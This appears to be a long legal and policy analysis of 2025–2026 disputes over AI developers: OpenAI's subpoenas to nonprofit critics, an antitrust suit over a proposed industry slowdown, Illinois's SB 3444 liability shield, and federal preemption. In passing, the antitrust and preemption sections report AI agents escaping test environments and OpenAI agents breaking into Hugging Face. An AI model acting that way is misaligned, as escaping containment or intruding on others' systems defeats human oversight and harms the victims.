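Many states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are suits brought mainly to wear down a critic. California's law lets the critic ask a judge to dismiss such a suit early, and if the judge does, the person who sued usually has to pay the critic's legal fees. Encode could have used this law if OpenAI had sued over what Encode wrote about the restructuring.

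However, a subpoena isn't a lawsuit against the person who receives it. California's statute lets a judge strike a "cause of action", or legal claim. In *Tendler v. www.jewishsurvivors.blogspot.com* (2008), a rabbi used subpoenas to try to identify anonymous bloggers who had criticised him. A California appeals court held that the bloggers couldn't use the statute because a subpoena contains no claim. The legislature later let people recover fees for defeating certain subpoenas that seek to identify online speakers in out-of-state cases. That change wouldn't have helped Encode, because its name was on its brief and its subpoena came from a federal case, where different rules apply.

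A company that wants to burden its critics takes less legal risk by subpoenaing them in a lawsuit someone else brought than by suing them, because critics who fight a subpoena can win only the right to withhold their documents. The risk is also lower for a company with innocent motives, since the rules don't require it to explain its motives unless someone challenges the subpoena.

### Donor and membership records

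The Constitution gives associations more protection than Rule 45 does. In 1956 Alabama sued to expel the NAACP from the state and obtained a court order for the names and addresses of its members there. The NAACP refused, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP. Members who had been publicly identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats and violence, and the justices reasoned that forced disclosure would deter people from joining.

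The rule also applies when a private party wants the records, because a court would have to order the group to hand them over. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage sought the internal messages of the campaign that had passed it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the campaign and set out a test. The group must first show that disclosure would plausibly discourage people from joining it or speaking freely within it. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is carefully tailored.

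Under that test, OpenAI's demand for the names of all Encode's funders would probably fail, because a donor with no link to Musk has no bearing on whether Musk harassed OpenAI. Its demand for records of donations from Musk was much more relevant, though OpenAI could have asked Musk for them. Mowshowitz, who calls his own legal analysis amateur, also thought the demand for Musk's donation records was reasonable, but he considered the demand about SB 53 indefensible. The Supreme Court strengthened donors' position in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors.

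The *Perry* court limited its holding to private messages among the core group who planned the campaign. Calvin says OpenAI wanted his texts and emails with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and few of those people were planning Encode's strategy. For messages with the others, Encode would have had to rely mainly on the ordinary objection that they were irrelevant to Musk's case. This argument is strong, but its success depends more on the individual judge.

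### What the demands did to the groups

Johnston suffered the best-documented harm. After the subpoenas arrived, he tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer refused. At least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as its reason. Without such insurance, a group has to consider whether publishing even an accurate report might bankrupt it.

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, though those lawyers could have spent the time on another client. The groups' own lost working time is harder to measure. Encode has three full-time employees, so a week of searching messages would take a noticeable share of its capacity, but neither Calvin nor Johnston described a particular project he had to drop. Calvin called the period the most stressful of his career.

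The evidence that the subpoenas silenced anyone is weaker. Calvin held back the story about SB 53 until the governor had signed the bill, but he did so because he wanted legislators to discuss the bill rather than Encode's quarrel with OpenAI. Encode kept campaigning, and in February 2026 it was again disputing OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework. That same year, LASST organised the brief defending California's training-data law against xAI. Johnston wrote that the pressure hadn't worked on him, but might have if he had been "a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

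His remark points to a gap in the evidence. Reporters know about the seven groups because those groups talked. The count would miss any group that quietly dropped its campaign after receiving a subpoena, or never started one after reading the news. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2026 that the subpoenas were one reason nonprofit and foundation leaders were uneasy about OpenAI, though those leaders may still fund its critics.

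Sources inside AI companies are probably the most likely to stop talking. The Midas Project drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for *The OpenAI Files*, its 50-page report on the company. If OpenAI had obtained records of those conversations, it would have learned who had talked. Even a failed demand for such records gives other employees a reason to stay silent, and outsiders depend on them to learn what a developer keeps out of its published reports.

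But the subpoenas also brought the groups a great deal of attention. Few people outside AI policy had heard of Encode before Calvin's thread on X went viral. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation didn't see the attention as a clear benefit, because the public got a story about subpoenas "instead of a story of what's really at stake here".

SB 53 became law in September 2025, less than two months after the subpoenas reached Encode, so the demands didn't stop the bill. Its passage isn't evidence that the publicity helped, because Calvin's thread appeared on 10 October, after the signing, and there had been only limited coverage before then. On the evidence available, a few small groups lost money, insurance and sleep because of the subpoenas, which had no visible effect on the laws or agreements those groups were working for.

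### Without Musk's suit

OpenAI could send these subpoenas only because Musk had sued it. It had other ways to answer its critics. When a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, the company replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions", which placed no burden on the critics. The Decoder notes that some of the groups also faced complaints from OpenAI, so the company would probably have put some pressure on them without the lawsuit, but a complaint can't compel a critic to hand over private messages.

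Musk's conduct mattered as much as the fact that he sued. He owned a competitor, had tried to buy OpenAI and was facing a counterclaim for harassment, so the identity of his allies was arguably relevant. A family suing over a suicide gives OpenAI no comparable reason to ask who funds an AI policy group. Having a rival as the plaintiff therefore exposed the safety movement to subpoenas, in addition to any damage Musk did to its credibility.

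OpenAI still alleges a coordinated campaign against it. In April 2026 Kwon wrote to the two attorneys general accusing Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against the company, according to a Sacramento Bee story carried by ArcaMax. On a web page about Musk, OpenAI also describes a smear campaign by him and his "intermediaries" but doesn't accuse any of the seven nonprofits of taking part.

### What a group can do beforehand

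The most useful precautions are cheap, but a group has to take them before a subpoena arrives. Johnston looked for insurance only after receiving one. A group that expects to criticise a large company can buy insurance, check whether it covers answering subpoenas as well as defending lawsuits, and find a lawyer willing to work for free. It also needs someone to check the post, because it may lose the right to object to a subpoena if it misses the deadline.

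An advocacy group can also hold fewer sensitive records. It may lawfully delete old messages on a fixed schedule under a written policy, as long as it follows the policy consistently and stops deleting once it receives a subpoena or expects to be sued. The names of confidential sources are safest when they are stored in few places and only a few people have access. If a judge orders disclosure, the group can ask that only the other side's outside lawyers see the documents.

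A watchdog that publishes reports may have a further defence. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1977), the Tenth Circuit, which covers Oklahoma, allowed a documentary filmmaker with no regular newspaper job to claim the protection that journalists have for their sources. He was not a party to the suit, which concerned contamination at a plutonium plant, but a company that was a party wanted his material. Johnston was in much the same position. A dispute over Johnston's documents would normally have started in a federal court near him in Oklahoma, rather than in the California court hearing Musk's case.

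Filing a brief in someone else's suit brings some risk of a subpoena, but The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō stayed out and were subpoenaed anyway. Suing brings much more risk. The four nonprofits that sued the leading developers in November 2026 will face discovery as parties if their case gets past a motion to dismiss. The companies can then request budgets, plans and staff records to test the groups' claim that they had to divert resources, and *Perry* will protect that material much less than it would have protected Encode's donor list.

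## The antitrust suit over slowing AI development

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. They want to represent all other paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs think a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They are seeking compensation and a court order, not safer AI, and a victory would make it harder for developers to be cautious together.

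### From an essay to a complaint

The case centres on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September. Amodei argues that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

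The subscribers treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said three days after the essay that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and it doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

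The plaintiffs object only to an agreement among rivals to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they don't mind if the companies ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between for-profit companies control its safety. He may well believe that competition is safer, but his clients' legal claim is about the value of a subscription.

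No judge appears to have ruled on any part of the case by early December 2026.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can violate it without signing anything, but they must have committed to a common plan. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI driven market*, which discusses California's own antitrust statute, describes agreement as the dividing line between legal and illegal conduct. If rivals watch one another and knowingly behave alike without an agreement, they generally break no law.

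The Supreme Court applied that distinction to public statements in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed not to compete in one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said that competing there might earn "a quick dollar" but that this "doesn't make it right". The Court held that a complaint about parallel behaviour must include facts that make an agreement plausible. It ordered the case dismissed because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and an executive's opinion about how the industry should behave was not enough to meet that standard.

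The subscribers' best precedent is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain had written to eight film distributors, asking them to impose restrictions on cinemas that showed their films later and at lower prices. Every letter named all eight recipients. The Court inferred an agreement without proof that the distributors had talked to one another, because each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan would work only if nearly all joined.

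Amodei's essay was an equally open proposal to his rivals, and slowing down alone would hurt any of them. The complaint supports the second point with a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Courts treat conduct that would hurt a company acting alone as one sign of an agreement.

However, the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* went on to do what the letter asked. The subscribers sued six days after the essay appeared, too early to show that any company had held back a model because the others had promised to do the same. The public replies also seem to have included none of the terms a working agreement would need, such as how much the companies would slow down, which models they would delay and for how long. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time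 after its agents escaped from a test environment again. A company in that position has an obvious reason to pause, whatever its competitors do.

Lehane's remark is the most useful evidence for the subscribers because it describes joint work rather than shared opinions, but it doesn't specify what the work was. If the companies were comparing methods for containing agents, the remark does them little harm, but if they were discussing release dates, it could be the start of a serious case. A judge might dismiss the complaint for leaving that question open, or might let the subscribers look for the answer in discovery. Dismissal seems more likely on the present evidence.

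The subscribers must also show that the agreement has hurt them or threatens to. Damages would be difficult to establish, since a court would have to estimate how good the chatbots would have been without an agreement that was less than a week old. The subscribers could seek an injunction based on a threatened loss alone.

### Why safety is a poor defence

If discovery did turn up an agreement, the court would have to decide how to judge it. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, the defendants then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. A promise to release weaker models,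 or to release them later, looks much like a limit on output. The companies would argue for the rule of reason, but even then they couldn't win by proving that faster development was dangerous.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider a safety argument for limiting competition. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen one of them. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, making bridges and buildings less safe. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court may ask how an agreement affects competition but not whether competition is good for the public. He wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". In 1986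 the Court rejected a similar argument from Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said they were protecting patients from bad decisions about treatment.

A developer who says that rushed AI models escape human control is making the same kind of argument as an engineer who says that cheap bridges fall down. The danger from AI could be far greater, but Stevens's reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the danger, because he left that judgment to Congress.

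Antitrust officials have good reason to distrust rivals who cooperate for the public's benefit. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share their work on reducing exhaust pollution. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay pollution controls, since none had to worry that another would install a better device first. The carmakers settled without admitting to this. A pact among AI developers could go wrong similarly if it set a low standard for safeguards and discouraged anyone from exceeding it.

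Courts are much more lenient toward joint safety standards than toward agreements to hold back, because standards help competition by letting customers compare products and giving them a reason to trust new ones. Companies lose that leniency if they rig the process. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipes. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable, because such standards deserve respect only when the process is fair and rests on expert judgment.

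A 1984 statute gives joint research some added protection. If companies notify the government of a research venture, courts judge them by the rule of reason, and those that lose usually pay only the plaintiffs' actual losses. The statute covers much of what developers would need for shared safety testing. But it doesn't protect a promise to restrict the members' other research, except where needed to guard confidential information, so it would not cover a pact to train smaller models.

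### What a weak claim can discourage

An antitrust plaintiff who wins damages receives three times the actual loss, plus lawyers' fees. Each member of the conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum and can't make the others contribute. Suppose 20 million subscribers each paid $240 a year, and a jury found that a year's slowdown had cost them 5 percent of that. The loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million, and a company that had only joined a few calls about the slowdown could owe all of it. Even a one-in-fifty chance of losing would give its lawyers reason to ask whether the calls were necessary.

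The cost of discovery can matter as much. In *Twombly*, the Supreme Court made dismissal easier partly because it worried that this cost would push defendants to settle weak cases. But suits based on public remarks sometimes survive a motion to dismiss. In 2016 a federal judge let passengers pursue a claim that the four largest US airlines had conspired to limit seats, based partly on what executives had told investors about "capacity discipline". Two of the airlines settled for $60 million in total before any court had decided whether there was a conspiracy.

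Climate policy offers the clearest evidence that antitrust risk can discourage cooperation. In March 2023 the reinsurer Munich Re, citing antitrust risk, left a UN-convened alliance of insurers that was setting targets for reducing emissions. Two months later, 23 US state attorneys general wrote to the members that their joint targets might be illegal. Most members left that year and the alliance closed in 2024, although no court had ruled on it. The members were also under political attack in the United States, so fear of antitrust law can't explain every departure. Separately, Texas and other states sued three large asset managers over their alleged use of climate groups to reduce coal production, and a judge let most of the claims proceed in 2025.

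The companies in *Buist* have a particular reason to say less in public. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Stan, the complaint uses this request to argue that the companies knew they were coordinating, and uses their decision to carry on without a waiver as proof of intent. The inference is unfair, since someone who asks for permission is at least as likely to be trying to obey the law, but it could still persuade a jury. A cautious lawyer would now advise executives not to raise the legal question in public, much as lawyers may advise against writing candidly about a model's dangers.

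Conditional promises are probably the most vulnerable to antitrust claims. A company in a race might be willing to delay a model if its competitors did too, and saying so could break the deadlock that the July statement described. But companies also propose illegal agreements by saying "we will if you will." Antitrust law still allows unconditional promises, but developers are less likely to make them because they would have to keep them even if their competitors didn't slow down.

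There is little sign so far that *Buist* has silenced anyone. Two months after the suit, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Both are safe under antitrust law, because courts protect requests for legislation and Anthropic took the steps on its own. Amodei might have chosen the same approach without the suit. Outsiders would probably not hear of any effect on private talks between the companies.

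### A waiver or guidance

Altman didn't think the companies needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", though he welcomed federal safety requirements. He is right about much safety work, including shared tests, warnings about attacks and decisions that each company makes alone, but Amodei's caution is justified for anything that sets a common pace of development.

An antitrust exemption has little support in Washington. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has often criticised technology companies, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a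 structure for safety talks that would not need one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026 also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance has worked before, as in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could normally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. Constantin points out that European companies have nobody to ask for the kind of waiver Amodei wants.

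However, guidance binds only the officials who issue it, and they can change their minds. It would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing, although a judge might have given it some weight. For cyberattack information, Congress went further in 2015 and exempted sharing by statute, which also protected companies from private suits. A similarly narrow exemption for AI might cover the exchange of test results and accounts of escaped agents, while leaving prices, customers and release dates under the ordinary rules. That would answer much of Hawley's objection, but it would not permit the coordinated slowdown that Amodei called for.

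The Defense Production Act might already allow a joint slowdown. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when he finds a threat to national defence, and companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. Officials must supervise the meetings and keep records, which would also address part of Rowley's complaint about private deals. Trump's opposition makes this unlikely for now. Legislators could avoid the antitrust problem by requiring every developer to meet the same safety conditions before training or releasing a model, because companies would then not need an agreement with their rivals.

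## Illinois SB 3444 and laws that limit liability

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois on 4 February 2026, would have shielded AI developers from damages claims over the worst accidents AI could cause. Bills like this are the usual example of lawsuits backfiring through the legislature. When suits succeed, or look likely to, an industry has a reason to ask for immunity. An immunity statute protects the whole industry until legislators repeal it, whereas a verdict is a one-time payment by one company.

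### The terms of the bill

SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. It would shield these developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also has to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. So if a hacker used a model to help shut down a power grid, the victims could still sue the developer for negligence.

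A developer would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To keep the shield, it would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a test report at release. These conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the company's procedures, including "whether and how" outsiders would assess the risks, so a company could comply by writing that no outsiders would. Nobody had to approve or audit the protocol. A developer could also skip both documents for a model that it expected to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated.

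Under the $1 billion threshold, a careless developer whose agent escaped and destroyed $900 million of property could have owed all of it, but would have owed nothing if the agent had destroyed $1.1 billion.

Like the free-speech approach that Volokh suggests, the recklessness standard would favour developers that don't look for dangers, because a plaintiff generally has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A developer that ran superficial tests, found nothing and published the required report would probably keep its liability shield.

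### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described SB 3444 as an initiative of OpenAI. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Two law professors also criticised the bill to Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind doesn't usually matter legally when its activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

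In May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony to the state senate in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbor. She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would bring state rules closer to emerging national standards, and had been "silent" on the safe harbor. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later called the blanket support an oversight. His explanation is hard to believe, since the safe harbor comes right after the definitions and the rest of the bill sets out its conditions.

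OpenAI and Anthropic then both backed SB 315, which came out of private talks that included the two companies, according to Moore's *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to hire outside auditors every year to check that they follow those plans (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Only state officials can enforce it, and the audits start in 2028 (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

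SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May after several deadline extensions. It appears to have gone no further, and it will expire when the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

### The gun makers' immunity

The closest precedent for the backfire argument is a federal law protecting gun makers. New Orleans sued the industry in October 1998, and Chicago did so the next month. More than 30 cities and counties eventually joined them, encouraged by the states' success against tobacco companies. Some argued that guns without locks or other safety features were defectively designed. Others argued that manufacturers created a public nuisance by supplying dealers they knew were feeding the illegal market. The cities wanted the industry to change its practices and pay for police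 and emergency care.

Illinois's highest court rejected Chicago's suit in 2004, but the highest courts of Ohio and Indiana let Cincinnati's and Gary's suits proceed. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration and several cities to fit locks to its guns and stop supplying dealers who broke a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted the company. Its British parent had bought it for $112 million in 1987 and sold it for $15 million in 2001. No other large manufacturer signed a similar agreement.

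Legislators reacted faster than the courts. Georgia barred Atlanta's suit within weeks of its filing in 1999, Louisiana passed a law against New Orleans's suit the same year, and most states had some form of immunity by 2005. That October Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their guns and required judges to dismiss pending cases. Congress cited the lawsuits in the Act as a reason for passing it. In return, Congress required little beyond having dealers supply a lock or other secure storage device with each handgun.

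The Act also blocked claims by people who had nothing to do with the cities' strategy. In 1999 a white supremacist murdered Joseph Ileto, a postal worker in Los Angeles. Ileto's mother sued Glock, which had made one of the gunman's weapons, and in 2003 the Ninth Circuit let her claim proceed. In 2009 the same court held that the Act barred her claim.

Congress left some exceptions. People can still sue over a gun that malfunctions, or sue a dealer who hands a gun to someone obviously dangerous. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation contributed to the harm. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to use the same exception against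 American manufacturers, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies helped dealers break the law.

Since 2021, New York, Illinois and several other states have passed laws on gun marketing and sales that plaintiffs can use to bring suits under this exception. Some members of Congress want to block such suits. A proposed amendment published on govinfo would bar claims over the misuse of guns "under any theory of liability, including statutory claims".

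The city suits probably backfired, since they provoked a national law that ended claims some courts had accepted and has lasted more than 20 years. Nobody knows how many shootings successful suits would have prevented.

AI developers may find such a law harder to get. Millions of gun owners saw lawsuits against the gun industry as an attack on their own rights and voted accordingly, but few people see lawsuits against AI companies that way. The AI industry does have money to spend on politics, though. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large stakes in AI, was the biggest donor in the 2026 midterm elections, giving $115.5 million.

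### Federal proposals to override state law

Since December 2025, federal officials have tried several times to limit what states can do about AI. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that uses federal funding and legal action against state AI laws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. The order doesn't limit damages suits, since a president alone can't cancel state law.

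The framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 recommends barring states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) concludes that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits, and Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* compares it to Section 230. The law firm Alston & Bird finds the framework's reach unclear.

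If "penalise" includes damages, the families of the people shot at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge could lose their claims, because those claims involve a crime by a user. The Raines' claim would be largely unaffected. So would California's suit over the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents did it.

Proposals in Congress have focused on catastrophic risk. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden some state laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July, the two representatives behind it, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, followed it with the FRONTIER Act. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, but would leave them free to protect consumers and children. The bill would also let the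 Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers who defied such an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. They had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

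A federal law that overrides state rules can end damages suits without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that had burst during surgery. A federal statute barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict under state law would impose one. The Senate Commerce Committee published a warning that a 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI would similarly block wrongful-death claims. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal from a budget bill. It therefore matters whether the next federal bill expressly preserves claims for damages. Even if it does, plaintiffs could no longer cite a breach of the overridden state rules as evidence of negligence.

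### Did lawsuits prompt the Illinois bill?

By the time Cunningham introduced SB 3444, OpenAI faced at least eight suits over deaths and other harm linked to ChatGPT. None of them came near the bill's threshold, and neither did the Tumbler Ridge attack a week later. The bill would not have ended any known case against OpenAI, so it is a poor response to those cases.

Others had also proposed limits on developers' liability before the Raines sued in August 2025. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill that June to protect developers from some claims over AI used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, if the developers published technical information about their models. A California bill, SB 813, offered protection to developers who obtained outside certification. Garcia had sued by then, but neither bill was aimed at companion chatbots.

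An industry can get protection from liability before anyone sues it. In 1957 Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents because companies would not build reactors without a limit. The limit was meant to last ten years, but Congress has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065. AI developers have the same motive to seek a limit, since a catastrophe could bankrupt them. SB 3444 would therefore probably have been introduced even without the chatbot suits.

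The best evidence that suits influence federal proposals is the White House framework's warning, quoted by Digital Health Insights, against "open-ended liability" that could lead to "excessive litigation". But the suits made SB 3444 harder to pass. At the April hearing, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited seven families who had sued after losing children to suicide. That testimony probably made legislators less willing to limit the liability of the companies being sued.

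### Shields in exchange for safety

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, proposed a more demanding bargain in 2025. The government would license private organisations to write safety standards and check that developers met them. Developers who joined voluntarily would get protection from damages claims over customers' misuse of their models. If one of these organisations ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the protection. Ball argues that specialists can update standards faster than legislators and set them more consistently than juries.

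Such a bargain improves safety only if its conditions make developers take more care than the threat of damages would. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. It can't pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is $500 million, and it would spend up to $250 million to halve the risk. With a liability shield, it would spend only what the conditions required. A shield that required $400 million of effective precautions would make people safer, but one that required only a few published summaries would make them less safe.

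In practice, liability gives developers less incentive than this, because plaintiffs struggle to prove causation and managers may not think about a lawsuit ten years away. A strict standard could give them more, so Ball's idea is much more defensible than SB 3444. The main weakness of Ball's idea is that the private organisations would compete for developers' business, which could make them lenient. Credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate their own securities, gave high grades to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of revocation is meant to prevent such leniency, but officials might hesitate to expose several large companies to lawsuits at once.

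SB 315 also weakens the case for the bargain. OpenAI and Anthropic supported its annual outside audits, and Illinois didn't have to offer immunity in return. Legislators might still need to offer immunity to get something developers resist more, such as letting outsiders stop a release.

### Stricter laws

Lawsuits over chatbots have also led legislators to increase liability. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, three months after Megan Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it. Users can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them. Another 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

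Cutinello reports that Illinois state senator Sue Rezin cited families' settlements with chatbot companies when she presented a bill to hold companies liable for dangerous answers. Another proposal in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would set rules for product liability claims against developers. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 to treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. A House Democrat has since drafted a bill to make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

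Most of these are still only proposals, as are the liability shields. The laws that California and Illinois have passed add duties for developers concerning children, reporting and audits, but they don't settle who pays for a catastrophe. If an AI system did cause one, developers would have a much stronger reason to ask for immunity, and Congress might be more willing to grant it to a company the government depended on.
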